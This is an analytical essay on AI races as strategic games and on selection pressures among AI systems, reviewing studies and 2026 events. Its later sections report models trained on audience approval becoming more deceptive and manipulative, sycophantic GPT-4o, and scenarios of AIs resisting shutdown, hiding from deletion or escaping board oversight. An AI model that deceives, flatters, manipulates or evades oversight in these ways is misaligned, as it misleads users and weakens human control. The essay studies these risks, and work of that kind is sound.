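Supporters of racing can accept that AI is dangerous and still argue that slowing it down would also slow safety research, because safety researchers learn most from the most powerful systems and may soon get those systems to do safety research. They can add that racing would bring cures for diseases sooner, and that a small lead could become a huge one if AI speeds up AI research. If they are right, a country that paused alone would give up the benefits and leave the dangerous systems to developers it trusts less.

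### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum represent this view as a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs T = 4, R = 3, P = 2 and S = 0, then argue for changing two of them.

They lower P from 2 to 1 because they think a race is more dangerous than its supporters admit. Even AI that does exactly what its developers intend could help a dictator, or frighten a rival into bombing data centres. A race also makes safety research less useful. A test that detects a dangerous system helps only if the developer can stop, and if AI progresses twice as fast, researchers have half as long to work with the systems at each level of capability.

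They lower T, the payoff for racing alone, from 4 to 3 because a country that does so may not dominate anyone. It might have to be many steps ahead to dominate, and its rival could steal the leading system or sabotage the project.

The first change makes a race worse but leaves it a prisoner's dilemma. The second makes T, the payoff for racing while the rival holds back, equal to R, the payoff when both hold back. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that racing is then no longer the dominant strategy. But racing is still never worse than holding back, and it is better if the rival races. Holding back is therefore as good as racing only if the rival is certain to hold back, which puts the trust threshold at 100%.

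They subtract the extra danger only when both countries race, but a country that races alone can also lose control of what it builds. If that risk lowered T to 2, the game would be a stag hunt with a threshold of 50%. If instead T stayed at 4 but a race were so dangerous that even defeat was better, P would fall below S and the game would be chicken.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the race is a stag hunt, which it calls a trust dilemma. It starts from the racers' own premise that superintelligence, AI far better than people at nearly everything, would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. If so, a rival has good reason to attack before the project is finished. Losing control of a system that can defeat every army would be catastrophic, and owners who kept control could use it to take over their own country. In the paper's illustrative payoffs,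 R is 10, T is 2, P is 1 and S is 0, so a state should hold back if it thinks the other is more than 11% likely to do the same.

A government might accept a small chance of disaster in return for victory, so Katzke and Futerman are too quick to think that any non-negligible chance of these dangers is enough to make both countries prefer not to build superintelligence. In one of their own examples, a country builds it despite the danger. The United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build it, which it considers just as bad, so it builds. It would hold back only if it were at least 90% sure that China would too. The risk of losing control makes mutual restraint attractive but doesn't make it any safer for either country to trust the other.

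### What moves the game from one type to another

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) calculates how dangerous superintelligence would have to be for states to pause rather than race. In its model, two states each decide once whether to race or pause. A state that wins safely gets 1, and the loser gets 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage. If the winner loses control, both states get −*C*. A winner that raced has a 15% chance of losing control, and a winner that paused has none.

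Two equally capable states that do the same thing each win half the time. How much a sprint helps depends on the uncertainty, σ. If σ is 0.1, a state that sprints alone wins 82% of the time. If *W* is 1, the loser of a safe race gets nothing, and the payoffs are as follows.

| Cost of losing control (*C*) | T | R | P | S | Game | Trust threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.06 | Prisoner's dilemma | |
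| 2 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.13 | −0.06 | Stag hunt | 79% |
| 5 | 0.08 | 0.50 | −0.33 | −0.43 | Stag hunt | 20% |
| 10 | −0.53 | 0.50 | −1.08 | −1.04 | Pausing is best whatever the other does | |

The game changes type when *C* reaches about 1.6 and again at about 8.9. Roussel and colleagues call the three ranges Preemption, Trust and Safe Harmony. A higher *C* lowers the payoff for racing alone (T) but doesn't change the payoff for pausing together (R), so T eventually drops below R.

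The other parameters move these two points. If the loser of a safe race got half of what the winner gets, the points would fall to about 0.3 and 3.9. Doubling σ to 0.2 lowers them to about 0.8 and 2.2, because a sprint then adds less to a state's chance of winning. The paper describes σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but in its formulas somebody always wins, so σ is closer to luck.

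A gap in capability creates a fourth "world", called Subversion. Suppose one state is far enough ahead to win 88% of the time when both race or both pause. The weaker state can raise its chance of winning from 12% to 38% by racing while the leader pauses. If *C* is between about 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses whatever its rival does, and the weaker state races. Reassuring the weaker state that the leader will pause doesn't help, because it already expects this. To pause as well, it would need to face a penalty for racing or be promised a large enough share of the benefits if it loses.

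The model probably overstates the benefits of a moratorium. In the model, states that pause still get superintelligence safely and without delay, whereas a real moratorium would postpone the benefits or give them up. Including that loss would lower R and raise the trust threshold. Nobody knows *C* either. Roussel and colleagues point to opinion polls, expert statements and the founding of AI safety institutes as signs that governments take the danger more seriously. This is decent evidence that perceived risk rose after 2023, but a government can be worried and still think winning is worth the risk.

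### Companies that can respond to each other

Companies keep adjusting their decisions during a race. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models this with two firms that can change speed at any moment and can each see how far the other has got. A firm's profits grow with its own capability and shrink with its rival's. Safety improves at a steady rate, and whenever the more advanced firm's AI is ahead of safety, a disaster can happen that would end both firms' profits.

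Suppose that developing at full speed raises a firm's profits at a rate of 40% a year and lowers its rival's at 30%, and that safety improves at half of full speed. To keep things simple, let the risk of disaster be the same however far AI is ahead of safety. If both firms race, their profits grow by 10% a year until disaster strikes. If both keep level with safety, which the paper calls pacing, profits grow by 5% a year with no risk. The outcome depends on the yearly risk of disaster:

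- Below 5%, both firms do better by racing together than by pacing together, and permanent pacing is not an equilibrium.
- Between 5% and 20%, both would rather pace. Pacing is an equilibrium, because each firm knows that the other would answer a sprint with a sprint. But racing is an equilibrium too, as in a stag hunt.
- Above 20%, racing forever is no longer an equilibrium, because a firm in the lead gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does.

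In the first range, both firms prefer P to R, an order that game theorists call deadlock, so they are not trapped in the race, though it is easy to think they are. Everyone else might still want the race to end, since the firms in this model count a disaster only as an end to their profits. Both firms could accept a 4% yearly chance of catastrophe that would appall the public. Helping the firms trust each other would not change their choice. A law would have to make the danger more expensive for them.

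Secrecy makes pacing harder, because a firm can build a lead before its rival notices. With the numbers above, a discount rate of 15% and a yearly risk of 6%, pacing would last only if firms could hide new systems for no more than about eight months. That limit would rise to more than three years if the yearly risk were 10%. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working within the companies could shorten the time before rivals notice. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six staff of the nonprofit evaluator METR access much like that of its own employees.

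This seems to contradict Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, who found that knowing more about rivals makes a race more dangerous. But the teams in their model choose a level of safety once and cannot react, so they can use information only to judge when cutting corners would benefit them. If rivals can respond, information also deters cheating. Transparency is therefore likely to help only if a company that sees a rival racing ahead still has time to respond.

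### People and language models in a race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had people play a race online. They recruited 471 people, of whom 340 finished. Each played as a company against one competitor and chose Safe or Unsafe in every round. Safe moved the company forward one step and Unsafe one and a half. The race lasted at least five rounds, and from then on each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The company in front won 100 units, worth £2, and tied companies split the prize. A winner could then lose everything, with a probability equal to the share of its choices that had been Unsafe multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

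Each round also paid the players a small amount. Each got 1 unit if both chose Safe and 2 if both chose Unsafe. If only one chose Unsafe, that player got 2.4 and the other got 0.6. Taken alone, a round is a deadlock, because both players do better if both choose Unsafe than if both choose Safe.

The risk at the end changes that. A race lasts nine rounds on average, so two players who always choose Safe can expect 50 + 9 = 59 units each. Two who always choose Unsafe can expect 50 + 18 = 68, multiplied by the chance of keeping it. Mutual safety is therefore better once the maximum risk is above about 13%. For players who stick to one choice throughout, the three groups faced these games:

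| Maximum risk | T | R | P | S | Game | Unsafe choices after the first round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 109 | 59 | 61 | 5 | Deadlock | 64% |
| 60% | 49 | 59 | 27 | 5 | Stag hunt, threshold 68% | 56% |
| 90% | 12 | 59 | 7 | 5 | Stag hunt, threshold 3% | 56% |

None of the groups was in a prisoner's dilemma, which would have required a maximum risk between about 13% and 51%.

The researchers had predicted that people would play more safely at 90% than at 60%, but players didn't. This is surprising if they were weighing up how far to trust each other, since the threshold is much lower at 90%. But the table doesn't show that, against a player who always chooses Safe, a rival can win by half a step at little risk by choosing Unsafe just once. People's taste for gambling, which the researchers measured separately, didn't predict their choices either.

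The clearest pattern was that the odds of choosing Unsafe were more than twice as high if the opponent had just done so, though the researchers had not planned this analysis. The effect in the paper's title is weaker. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, the one who was behind was more likely to switch to Unsafe, but this was statistically significant in only one of two versions of the full analysis. The experiment differs from a real AI race in that only winners could suffer a setback. If a company lost control of a superintelligence, its competitors would not be safe either.

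Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues gave the same game to seven language models in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026). In the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time. Among the models, the rate was lowest for GPT-5-nano (17%) and highest for three Gemini models (73% to 83%), with Claude Sonnet 5 at 22% and Claude Opus 5 at 33%. Most models also played in far fewer ways than people did.

A model that chooses Safe may not have understood the race. Pham and colleagues found that one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out how a move would change the race only 22% of the time. Instructions also affected the choices models made. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 33% of the time when it was last and 20% when it was leading. After being told to act as a very risk-tolerant executive, it chose Unsafe 50% of the time when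 last and 63% when leading. Neither pattern is good evidence of the model's general attitude to danger.

*GT-HarmBench* (2026) covers more situations, with 2,009 high-stakes scenarios based on games such as the prisoner's dilemma, the stag hunt and chicken. Fifteen leading models chose the action that was best for everyone in 62% of cases.

### What companies and governments did in 2026

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement asking Washington to back joint work with other countries on tools for slowing AI down. In September, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued for pacing in an essay. Fudenberg and Koh recount that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon supported the idea.

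This behavior fits both a stag hunt, where each company would stop if it could check that the others had stopped, and a prisoner's dilemma, where companies would praise restraint because each gains if its rivals slow down. The employees' statement is slightly better evidence of a stag hunt, because they ask for tools rather than promises, but employees don't decide how fast their companies move.

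Amodei also asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver, so that companies could discuss safety without breaking competition law. Altman replied that safety work didn't need to wait for one. A waiver for talks would help most if the race is a stag hunt. If it is a prisoner's dilemma, the companies would need permission to punish each other for cheating, or a government to do it for them.

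On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*). They alleged that the leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors. On this view, the companies want to escape a costly contest at their customers' expense, as PayPal and X.com did when they merged. That could be true even if AI is dangerous, because the same slowdown can make everyone safer and leave customers with worse products. The lawsuit may also lower R if companies expect to pay damages for slowing down together, and each would then need more trust in the others before it would stop.

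In November six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*, the text has no deadlines and no common limits on risk, and the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. If the race is a stag hunt, shared alerts could build some trust among companies, but the Call can't reassure the United States and China about each other. If the race is a prisoner's dilemma, the Call would achieve very little because it has no penalties.

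Companies' behavior when restraint requires a sacrifice would be better evidence. If inspectors confirmed that one leading company had slowed down, its rivals would slow down too in a stag hunt but press ahead in a prisoner's dilemma. Companies' reactions to a proposed law that punished all of them for racing would help identify a deadlock. They should welcome the law in a prisoner's dilemma, because it would give them R instead of P, but lobby against it in a deadlock. It would also be revealing if a company praised pacing in public but refused to let trusted inspectors see its unreleased systems.

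That last sign is less reliable for states. A government might sincerely want a treaty and still refuse inspections, because inspectors checking its compliance could also learn military secrets. Katzke and Futerman think this problem is manageable for superintelligence, since a project to build it would need the largest data centres and would be easy to tell apart from ordinary civilian AI. They concede that checking would be harder if developers learned to spread the work over many smaller sites.

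## Worked case: selection among AI systems and the loss of human influence

Even if inspectors confirmed that every developer had slowed down and every AI did what its owner asked, people could still lose influence over what happens. In 2019, AI policy researchers Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe argued that most discussion of AI's dangers covered only accidents and misuse. They added *structural risk*, which comes from the incentives and relations among the parties. For example, suppose AI let one country find another's hidden nuclear missiles. Even if the system worked perfectly and nobody intended harm, both countries would have more reason to strike first in a crisis.

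*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) uses the similar term "systemic risks" for harms that no single actor intended, such as mass unemployment. It lists competition separately, as something that worsens every other kind of risk. Neither "structural risk" nor "systemic risk" specifies a mechanism. A structural risk could come from a strategic trap, from selection or from both.

### Hendrycks's argument

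Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that selection is the mechanism. His argument has six steps:

1. There will be many different AI systems, because armies, companies and individuals want different things from them.
2. New systems will resemble earlier ones. Developers copy and modify old models, and even a model trained from scratch reuses data and methods that worked before.
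3. Some kinds will spread faster than others.
4. Competition will weaken people's control over which kinds spread, since a company that checks every decision falls behind one that doesn't.
5. Selection will then favour selfish AIs, meaning those that spread at the expense of others.
6. These AIs will be much more capable than people, who will be unable to take back control.

Suppose one company tells its AI never to break the law, and another tells its AI not to get caught. The second AI has more options, so it will tend to earn more, and other companies will copy it. Similarly, an AI that is awkward to switch off will outlast one that is easy to switch off, whether or not either wants to survive.

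The first three steps are the standard conditions for selection. AI systems clearly meet them, but apple trees and sheepdogs do too, so we can't infer from these steps which traits will spread.

The fourth step is mostly a matter of choice, because companies decide how much to check. Hendrycks supports it by describing how developers moved from programs with rules that people could read, like the chess computer Deep Blue, to neural networks that work better but that nobody fully understands. This is good evidence that developers will give up transparency for performance. It is weaker evidence that they will give up control, because a modern chatbot can follow instructions in plain English, while Deep Blue could only play chess.

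The fifth step depends on a very broad meaning of "selfish". Hendrycks says that an AI that takes over a task and leaves a person jobless is often behaving selfishly, even without intent. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates the argument, also counts as selfish an AI that helps people build more intelligent but less understandable AIs. By this standard, tractors were selfish when they replaced farmhands. Customers who want to save labour will select for this kind of selfishness, but it doesn't follow that they will select for AIs that lie to them or resist being switched off.

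### Breeding or natural selection?

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich think AI development is more like dog breeding. Dogs meet the conditions for selection too, but people decide which of them breed, and an owner who wants a family pet doesn't breed from one that bites. The resulting dogs are often meek and obedient. The outcome depends on who controls reproduction, and so far people have decided which AI models to train, release and withdraw.

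Competition doesn't necessarily change this. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer because passengers avoid airlines that crash and regulators punish them. Boudry and Friederich admit that AI is harder to regulate, since it has many more uses and can fail in many more ways. They also acknowledge that a domesticated AI needn't be safe, because an army could breed AIs to kill, just as people have bred dogs to fight.

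They agree with Hendrycks about what would happen if AIs "went feral", copying themselves and competing for computing power without human supervision. Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), a shorter version of Boudry's case, calls natural selection a proven way of producing selfish and aggressive creatures. So the dispute is over whether AI development already resembles natural selection, or soon will.

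Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry, in a paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, think it is getting close. Their main objection to comparing AI development with cattle breeding is that farmers breed cattle for traits like milk, which don't affect who is in charge, while developers breed AIs for intelligence, the trait that lets people control other species. Boudry replies in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that chess programs have been far better than any human player for years and are no harder to control. Chess is weak evidence, though, because a chess program can only move pieces, while an AI agent with an email account and a budget has many more ways to get around its owner.

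They also point to open-weight models, which anyone can download and change. Boudry replies that selection by many people is still breeding, and that people with different tastes will breed AIs in different directions, as they did with dogs. This is true, but it also means nobody can recall a bad variety. Even if most breeders were careful, they might be unable to stop one who wasn't, just as the garment firms that kept their pledge couldn't stop a newcomer who had never signed it.

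Events in 2025 and 2026 provide some support for both sides. In April 2025 OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that flattered users excessively. The company had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to its training signals. It withdrew the version within days. In August it replaced GPT-4o with a newer model, but restored it for paying customers after many users complained. It retired the model from ChatGPT in February 2026. OpenAI made each of these decisions, as a breeder would, which supports Boudry and Friederich. But users' attachment kept the model in service for another six months, much as Hendrycks would expect, and this didn't require the model to have goals.

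The Darwin Gödel Machine, a 2025 system that Müller and his colleagues cite, is closer to open-ended evolution. It repeatedly picks a coding agent from an archive, has a language model rewrite it, and tests the new version. As Boudry points out, people chose the tests, so they still decided what counted as success.

Better evidence for Hendrycks's argument would be AI agents that earned money and paid for their own copies, or a harmful trait that became more common from one generation of models to the next despite developers' efforts to remove it. If feral AIs did appear, attempts to delete them would favour those best at hiding, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. Boudry expects a long contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, which has gone on for decades without a catastrophe. That precedent is reassuring only if feral AIs don't improve much faster than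 the defences.

### Selecting for approval

Breeders can also produce a trait they don't want if they can't see it. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained language models to win over an audience and found that the models also became more deceptive.

El and Zou used two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, and three tasks: selling products, campaigning for political candidates and posting about the news. In each task, a model wrote two messages about the same product, candidate or news story. Another AI, playing 20 different people, commented on the messages and chose between them. They then trained the model on the messages that most of this simulated audience preferred. In a second version of the training, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments. A different AI checked new messages for false claims and other problems.

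The paper's summary reports that

- a 6.3% increase in sales came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing;
- a 4.9% gain in votes came with 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populist rhetoric;
- a 7.5% increase in engagement on social media came with 188.6% more disinformation and 16.3% more encouragement of harmful behaviour.

The figure "6.3% more sales" means that the audience preferred the trained model's pitch to the untrained model's 56.3% of the time; nobody bought anything. The increases in bad behaviour are relative, and the starting rates were often low. The sales and election figures also combine results from different models or kinds of training. The table shows each result with the training that produced it.

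| Task | Model | Training | Wins against untrained model | Messages with the problem, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Llama | Preferred messages | 56.3% | False product claims: 2.3%, 2.4% |
| Sales | Llama | Messages and comments | 55.9% | False product claims: 2.3%, 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | Preferred messages | 52.4% | Disinformation: 5.7%, 7.0% |
| Elections | Llama | Messages and comments | 54.9% | Disinformation: 5.1%, 6.4% |
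| Social media | Qwen | Messages and comments | 57.5% | Disinformation: 1.7%, 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | Messages and comments | 52.4% | Disinformation: 7.8%, 5.5% |

The 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing amounts to about three more deceptive pitches per thousand. Qwen's disinformation on social media rose much more, but Llama's fell while its posts became more popular.

The models behaved this way although their instructions told them to stay truthful. One product description didn't mention what a watch's case was made of, and a trained model advertised it as silicone. The gain in persuasiveness also held with people, who preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions to the untrained model's in 520 of 925 comparisons.

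El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience defined by age, income and similar facts instead of life stories. False product claims and populist rhetoric rose again, by 18% and 19% on average. Election disinformation didn't change on average, and encouragement of harmful behaviour fell slightly. An earlier study by Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues (2024) supports the general finding. They trained models on feedback from simulated users, and the models learned to manipulate those users. Even when only 2% of users were easy to manipulate, the models learned to recognise them and treat them differently.

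Despite its name, *Moloch's Bargain* shows the effect of a flawed measure rather than a trap among rivals. El and Zou wanted messages that were persuasive and true, but the audience could judge only whether they were persuasive. Economists call this problem Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being reliable once people aim at it. During training, each model's drafts competed only with one another, so a company with no competitors could get the same result by rewarding whatever its customers liked.

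The experiment suggests how a trap could arise. Suppose two sellers split a market evenly, and training a model costs as much as one percentage point of sales. If only one seller trains, it gets 56% of the market, the equivalent of 55% after the cost, and the other gets 44%. If both train, they split the market evenly again and each is left with the equivalent of 49%, down from 50%. This is both a prisoner's dilemma and a positional competition. Customers are worse off too, because both sellers now make more false claims.

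The flawed measure and the trap need different remedies. A seller could fix the measure without help from competitors by checking every claim against the product description before rewarding a message. But if lying does sell more, an honest seller would lose customers to a dishonest one, so the trap requires a penalty for false advertising that applies to both. A company that supplies models can sometimes impose a rule on everyone who uses them. When El and Zou tried to train an OpenAI model on election messages, the company's system rejected the job. They report no similar restriction on sales, and such a rule can't bind people who train open-weight models on their own computers.

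### Critch's production web

Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) describes a catastrophe that no single person or AI causes. In one version, companies buy software that does managers' jobs. Those that automate less fall behind, and soon most companies in mining, construction and manufacturing have no human staff. They trade with each other faster than any regulator can follow. People enjoy cheap goods for a while, but the companies gradually use up farmland, water and finally oxygen.

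In another version, software replaces the engineers first, and in a third, banks automate instead of being bypassed. Every version ends the same way because competition to produce more drives them all. Critch compares this to a group of friends walking to a restaurant. If one wanders off, the others keep going and that friend catches up, and it doesn't matter who walks in front. He calls such a process "robust" and "agent-agnostic". It fits Flint's definition of an optimising system, and Critch likewise warns against treating it as an agent.

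The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano asked why the companies would behave like this if their AIs did what the shareholders wanted. He argued that such a company would also automate, trade and grow as fast as it could, but it would then give the proceeds to its owners and would not use up the oxygen they breathe. The story sounded to him like an ordinary failure to make each AI do what its owner wants.

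Critch answered that the boards themselves would loosen control. At first an automated chief executive would meet the board regularly to check that it was doing what the board wanted. The meetings would slow the company down, so the board would tell it to stop holding them. Every board would wish that the others had kept theirs. Critch thought research on bargaining between companies would do more to prevent this strategic trap than further work on making individual AIs obedient.

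He also warned that small errors compound. If an AI preserved 99.99% of the board's intentions each time it passed on a decision, only 37% would be left after 10,000 decisions. The calculation assumes that nobody corrects the errors along the way, but the meetings were meant to correct them.

Christiano's reply works well against the trap if keeping AIs obedient takes little effort. The boards skip their meetings only because checking takes time, so an AI that needed less checking would reduce the temptation to skip them. Critch conceded this. But two loyal AIs can still fight each other on behalf of owners who disagree, and Christiano himself saw war and insecure property as the more obvious dangers.

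They also disagreed about selection. Critch expected companies that cared only about growing to outcompete those that spent money on people. Christiano thought looking after people would cost so little that it would hardly matter. Suppose one company reinvests everything and grows by 5% a year, while another of the same size spends some of its profits on people and grows by 4%. After a century, the second company is 50 times as rich as it was at the start, though its share of their combined wealth has fallen from half to 28%. A smaller share therefore doesn't mean that people get less. Losing share becomes dangerous if both companies need something that can't grow, such as land, and the richer one can outbid the other or take it by force.

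### Gradual disempowerment

Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue more broadly in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences. If AI can fill all these roles, people could lose their influence without any AI seizing power. The argument combines several mechanisms.

| Step | Mechanism | What could help |
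|---|---|---|
| A company replaces its managers with AI because its rivals have | Strategic trap | A rule that people must approve certain decisions in every company |
| Companies that keep people in charge lose customers and shrink | Selection | Applying the rule to new and foreign companies as well |
| A government that needs fewer workers and soldiers has less reason to please them | Loss of bargaining power | Votes, rights and property that don't depend on having a job |

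The selection step could be slow. Suppose automated companies start with 1% of the economy and grow by 7% a year, while companies run by people grow by 2%. The automated ones would take 96 years to make up half of it. If they doubled in size every year, they would take less than seven years. As in the garment trade, the change would come sooner if companies also copied their rivals.

The third step can happen without rivals or differences in survival. Governments funded by oil already depend less on their citizens' taxes, and many are autocratic. Norway is an exception. It was a stable democracy before it found oil, and it has remained one. This suggests that people would do better to secure their rights before governments stop needing their work.

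Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, raised the objection that Christiano had made to Critch. He doubted that people would lose control in this way if developers could cheaply make each AI do what its user intended. People who noticed they were losing influence could ask their AIs how to keep it and get honest advice.

This is a good reply for people who own AIs or can still vote out a government, but it is less convincing for everyone else. An AI that obeys its owner perfectly could help a dictator do without soldiers who might refuse to fire on a crowd. And if copied minds pushed wages down to the cost of computing, people with no property would have little to bargain with, however obedient the AIs were. If Greenblatt's objection holds, the outcome therefore depends on who owns the AIs and how secure people's political rights are.

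### How experts rank competition

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts in 37 countries to judge 24 risks from AI. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see each other's answers and reasons, and can then change their own. There were three rounds in late 2025.

The experts rated "competitive dynamics", meaning a race that leads developers or states to release unsafe systems, among the five most severe risks. Its average score was 3.49 out of 5, the same as for dangerous capabilities and for weapons and cyberattacks. On average, the experts gave it a 16.6% chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years if companies and governments carried on as they were. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

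When all participants chose their three greatest concerns from the whole list, competitive dynamics didn't make the top five. People may have chosen the harms they feared, such as cyberattacks, over a cause that makes many harms more likely. The difference may also arise because experts in the first exercise rated only risks in their own fields, and specialists may be especially worried about what they study. Saeri and colleagues add that specialists tend to give higher odds of extreme outcomes than people with good forecasting records, so the ranking is probably more reliable than the percentages.

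The experts thought that practical, affordable measures could cut the chance of catastrophe from competition to 7%. They were less hopeful about AI concentrating power in a few hands, where they estimated that similar measures could cut the chance only from 18% to 11%. One expert explained that the organisations developing AI are often the ones best placed to profit from it, so their advantage is self-reinforcing.

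## Whether one name for all of these helps or misleads

Experts in the survey rated "competitive dynamics" as one risk, although a race between companies and a race between states need different remedies. "Moloch" covers far more, from academic publishing to cancer. Such a broad word could still be useful if the cases do share one mechanism, or if it changes how people think and act.

### What the name does well

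The name draws attention away from villains and towards incentives. Alexander's example of a garment maker who pays badly explains why a kinder owner who paid more might go bankrupt. Without that explanation, a reader may put the low pay down to greed. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who has criticised the name at length, accepts this advantage. He thinks people who blame Moloch are at least not blaming each other, and he would keep the word as a rallying cry.

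The mechanisms can also reinforce one another, which someone who studies them separately may miss. In Skyrms's stag hunt, hunting stag is the better choice if a partner is more than 75% likely to do the same. Suppose 80 of a valley's 100 hunters hunt stag, the other 20 hunt hare from habit, and they pair up at random each season. About 16 of the stag hunters get a hare hunter as a partner and catch nothing. If food is plentiful, they live on stored food, and hunting stag is still the better choice.

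If the population has grown until nobody has any food stored, those 16 stag hunters starve. That leaves 64 stag hunters out of 84, or 76%. Another season like it leaves about 49 out of 69, or 71%, and then even hunters who would like to cooperate do better hunting hare. Growth used up the stores, selection removed many of the trusting hunters, and the survivors face a worse choice. Someone who looked only at that choice would recommend rebuilding trust, but the next hungry season would reduce it again.

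These mechanisms can make each other worse, which is a good reason to study them together but doesn't make them one mechanism. Malnutrition and measles also make each other worse, but the measles vaccine doesn't prevent malnutrition.

### Attempts at a single account

The most exact attempt to describe these traps as one mechanism is Wilberg's model in *Why Moloch is actually the God of Evolutionary Prisoner’s Dilemmas*. Alexander compares time to a river that runs downhill to the sea, and Wilberg interprets the sea as a population with no cooperators left. The model makes a clear prediction, but it can't explain population growth, and it doesn't apply to a dollar auction, where nobody reproduces or dies.

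Wilberg thinks the most comprehensive interpretation of "Moloch" may be the chapter on collective action problems in Dan Hendrycks's textbook on AI safety, which covers standard models from the prisoner's dilemma to arms races. A collection of models can fit more cases than a single equation. But the reader still has to work out which model applies to a given case, and the term "collective action problem" poorly describes a valley whose population would grow even if no family harmed its neighbours.

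Dasdan (2025), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, starts from two puzzles. In 1930 John Maynard Keynes predicted a 15-hour working week within a hundred years, but people still work far longer than that. AI development is speeding up although leading researchers warn that it could be catastrophic. Dasdan argues that both have the same structure, which he defines by five conditions:

- Several parties decide independently.
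- Each chooses between restraint and seeking an advantage, which harms the others.
- Seeking an advantage is better for each party whatever the others do.
- All of them would be better off if they all showed restraint.
- Something makes agreements hard to enforce.

The third and fourth conditions describe a prisoner's dilemma with any number of players. Together they guarantee that the only equilibrium is one that everybody would like to leave. Earlier versions of the paper also said the reverse, that any trap of this kind must meet the conditions. The version of November 2026 corrects this, because the reverse holds only if the parties are alike. Here is the paper's counterexample, with names added and Al's payoff first:

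| | Bea cooperates | Bea defects |
|---|---|---|
| Al cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Al defects | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Anyone who looks for one game that describes both Al and Bea will miss that only Bea needs to be penalized. Al is in a stag hunt, since he would cooperate if Bea did. Bea is in a prisoner's dilemma and defects whatever Al does, so Al defects too and they get 1 each. Reassuring Al would only get him exploited, but fining Bea more than 1 for defecting would make both of them cooperate.

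Dasdan also calculates when the threat of ending cooperation can replace outside enforcement. Let *w* be the chance of another round, as before, and suppose each betrayal has a probability *q* of coming to light. If the parties cooperate until they discover a betrayal and then defect forever, cooperation can last when

*wq*(R − P) ≥ (1 − *w*)(T − R).

If T is 4, R is 3 and P is 2, *w* must be at least 1/2 when players detect every betrayal, and at least 4/5 when they detect only one in four.

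His "Tragedy Index" is less helpful. Dasdan grades five dimensions, one for each condition, from 10 (low) to 10,000 (extreme), and the index is their geometric mean. AI governance scores 3,981, climate change and bank runs score 1,000 each, and hockey players who refuse to wear helmets score 16. He makes clear that the grades are his own judgments. The larger problem is that different games can get the same score. Most depositors are happy to leave their money in a bank if others do, so a government guarantee can stop a run and may never have to pay out. A country that gains by polluting whatever others do will keep polluting even if it is certain that others will cut their emissions.

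All five conditions also assume a fixed set of players, so they don't cover cancer or Alexander's rats.

### Ngo's rival god

In his dialogue *Meditations on Mot*, Ngo uses another Canaanite god, Mot, to stand for the lack of technology. He blames Mot for diseases that nobody can cure and for the absence of flying cars. This sounds odd because no force is holding medicine back. The missing cures don't exist yet because they are hard to develop.

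Ngo thinks people start without coordination and have to invent it piece by piece. He considers the limited liability company as important an invention as the steam engine. He also thinks that people who picture one enemy look for one solution, such as Alexander's Gardener, when real agreements require years of bargaining, building trust and fixing whatever goes wrong. He would therefore stop treating Moloch as a cause.

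Wilberg replies that Ngo's objection works only if "Moloch" means a loose collection of coordination problems. In his evolutionary model, something does act against cooperation.

Each of them is right about some of the cases. One way to tell which cases is to ask whether a good arrangement would last if people set it up and then stopped enforcing it. Sweden's drivers switched from the left side of the road to the right on one day in September 1967. They would hardly have drifted back without enforcement, because nobody wants to drive on the left alone. Before the switch they lacked only an agreed date, and no force was pushing against them. The garment makers' pledge is different, because low-wage newcomers gradually replace the firms that signed it. Ngo could fairly answer that this pressure can be explained without blaming a god, but anyone designing such a pledge still has to know that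 the pressure exists.

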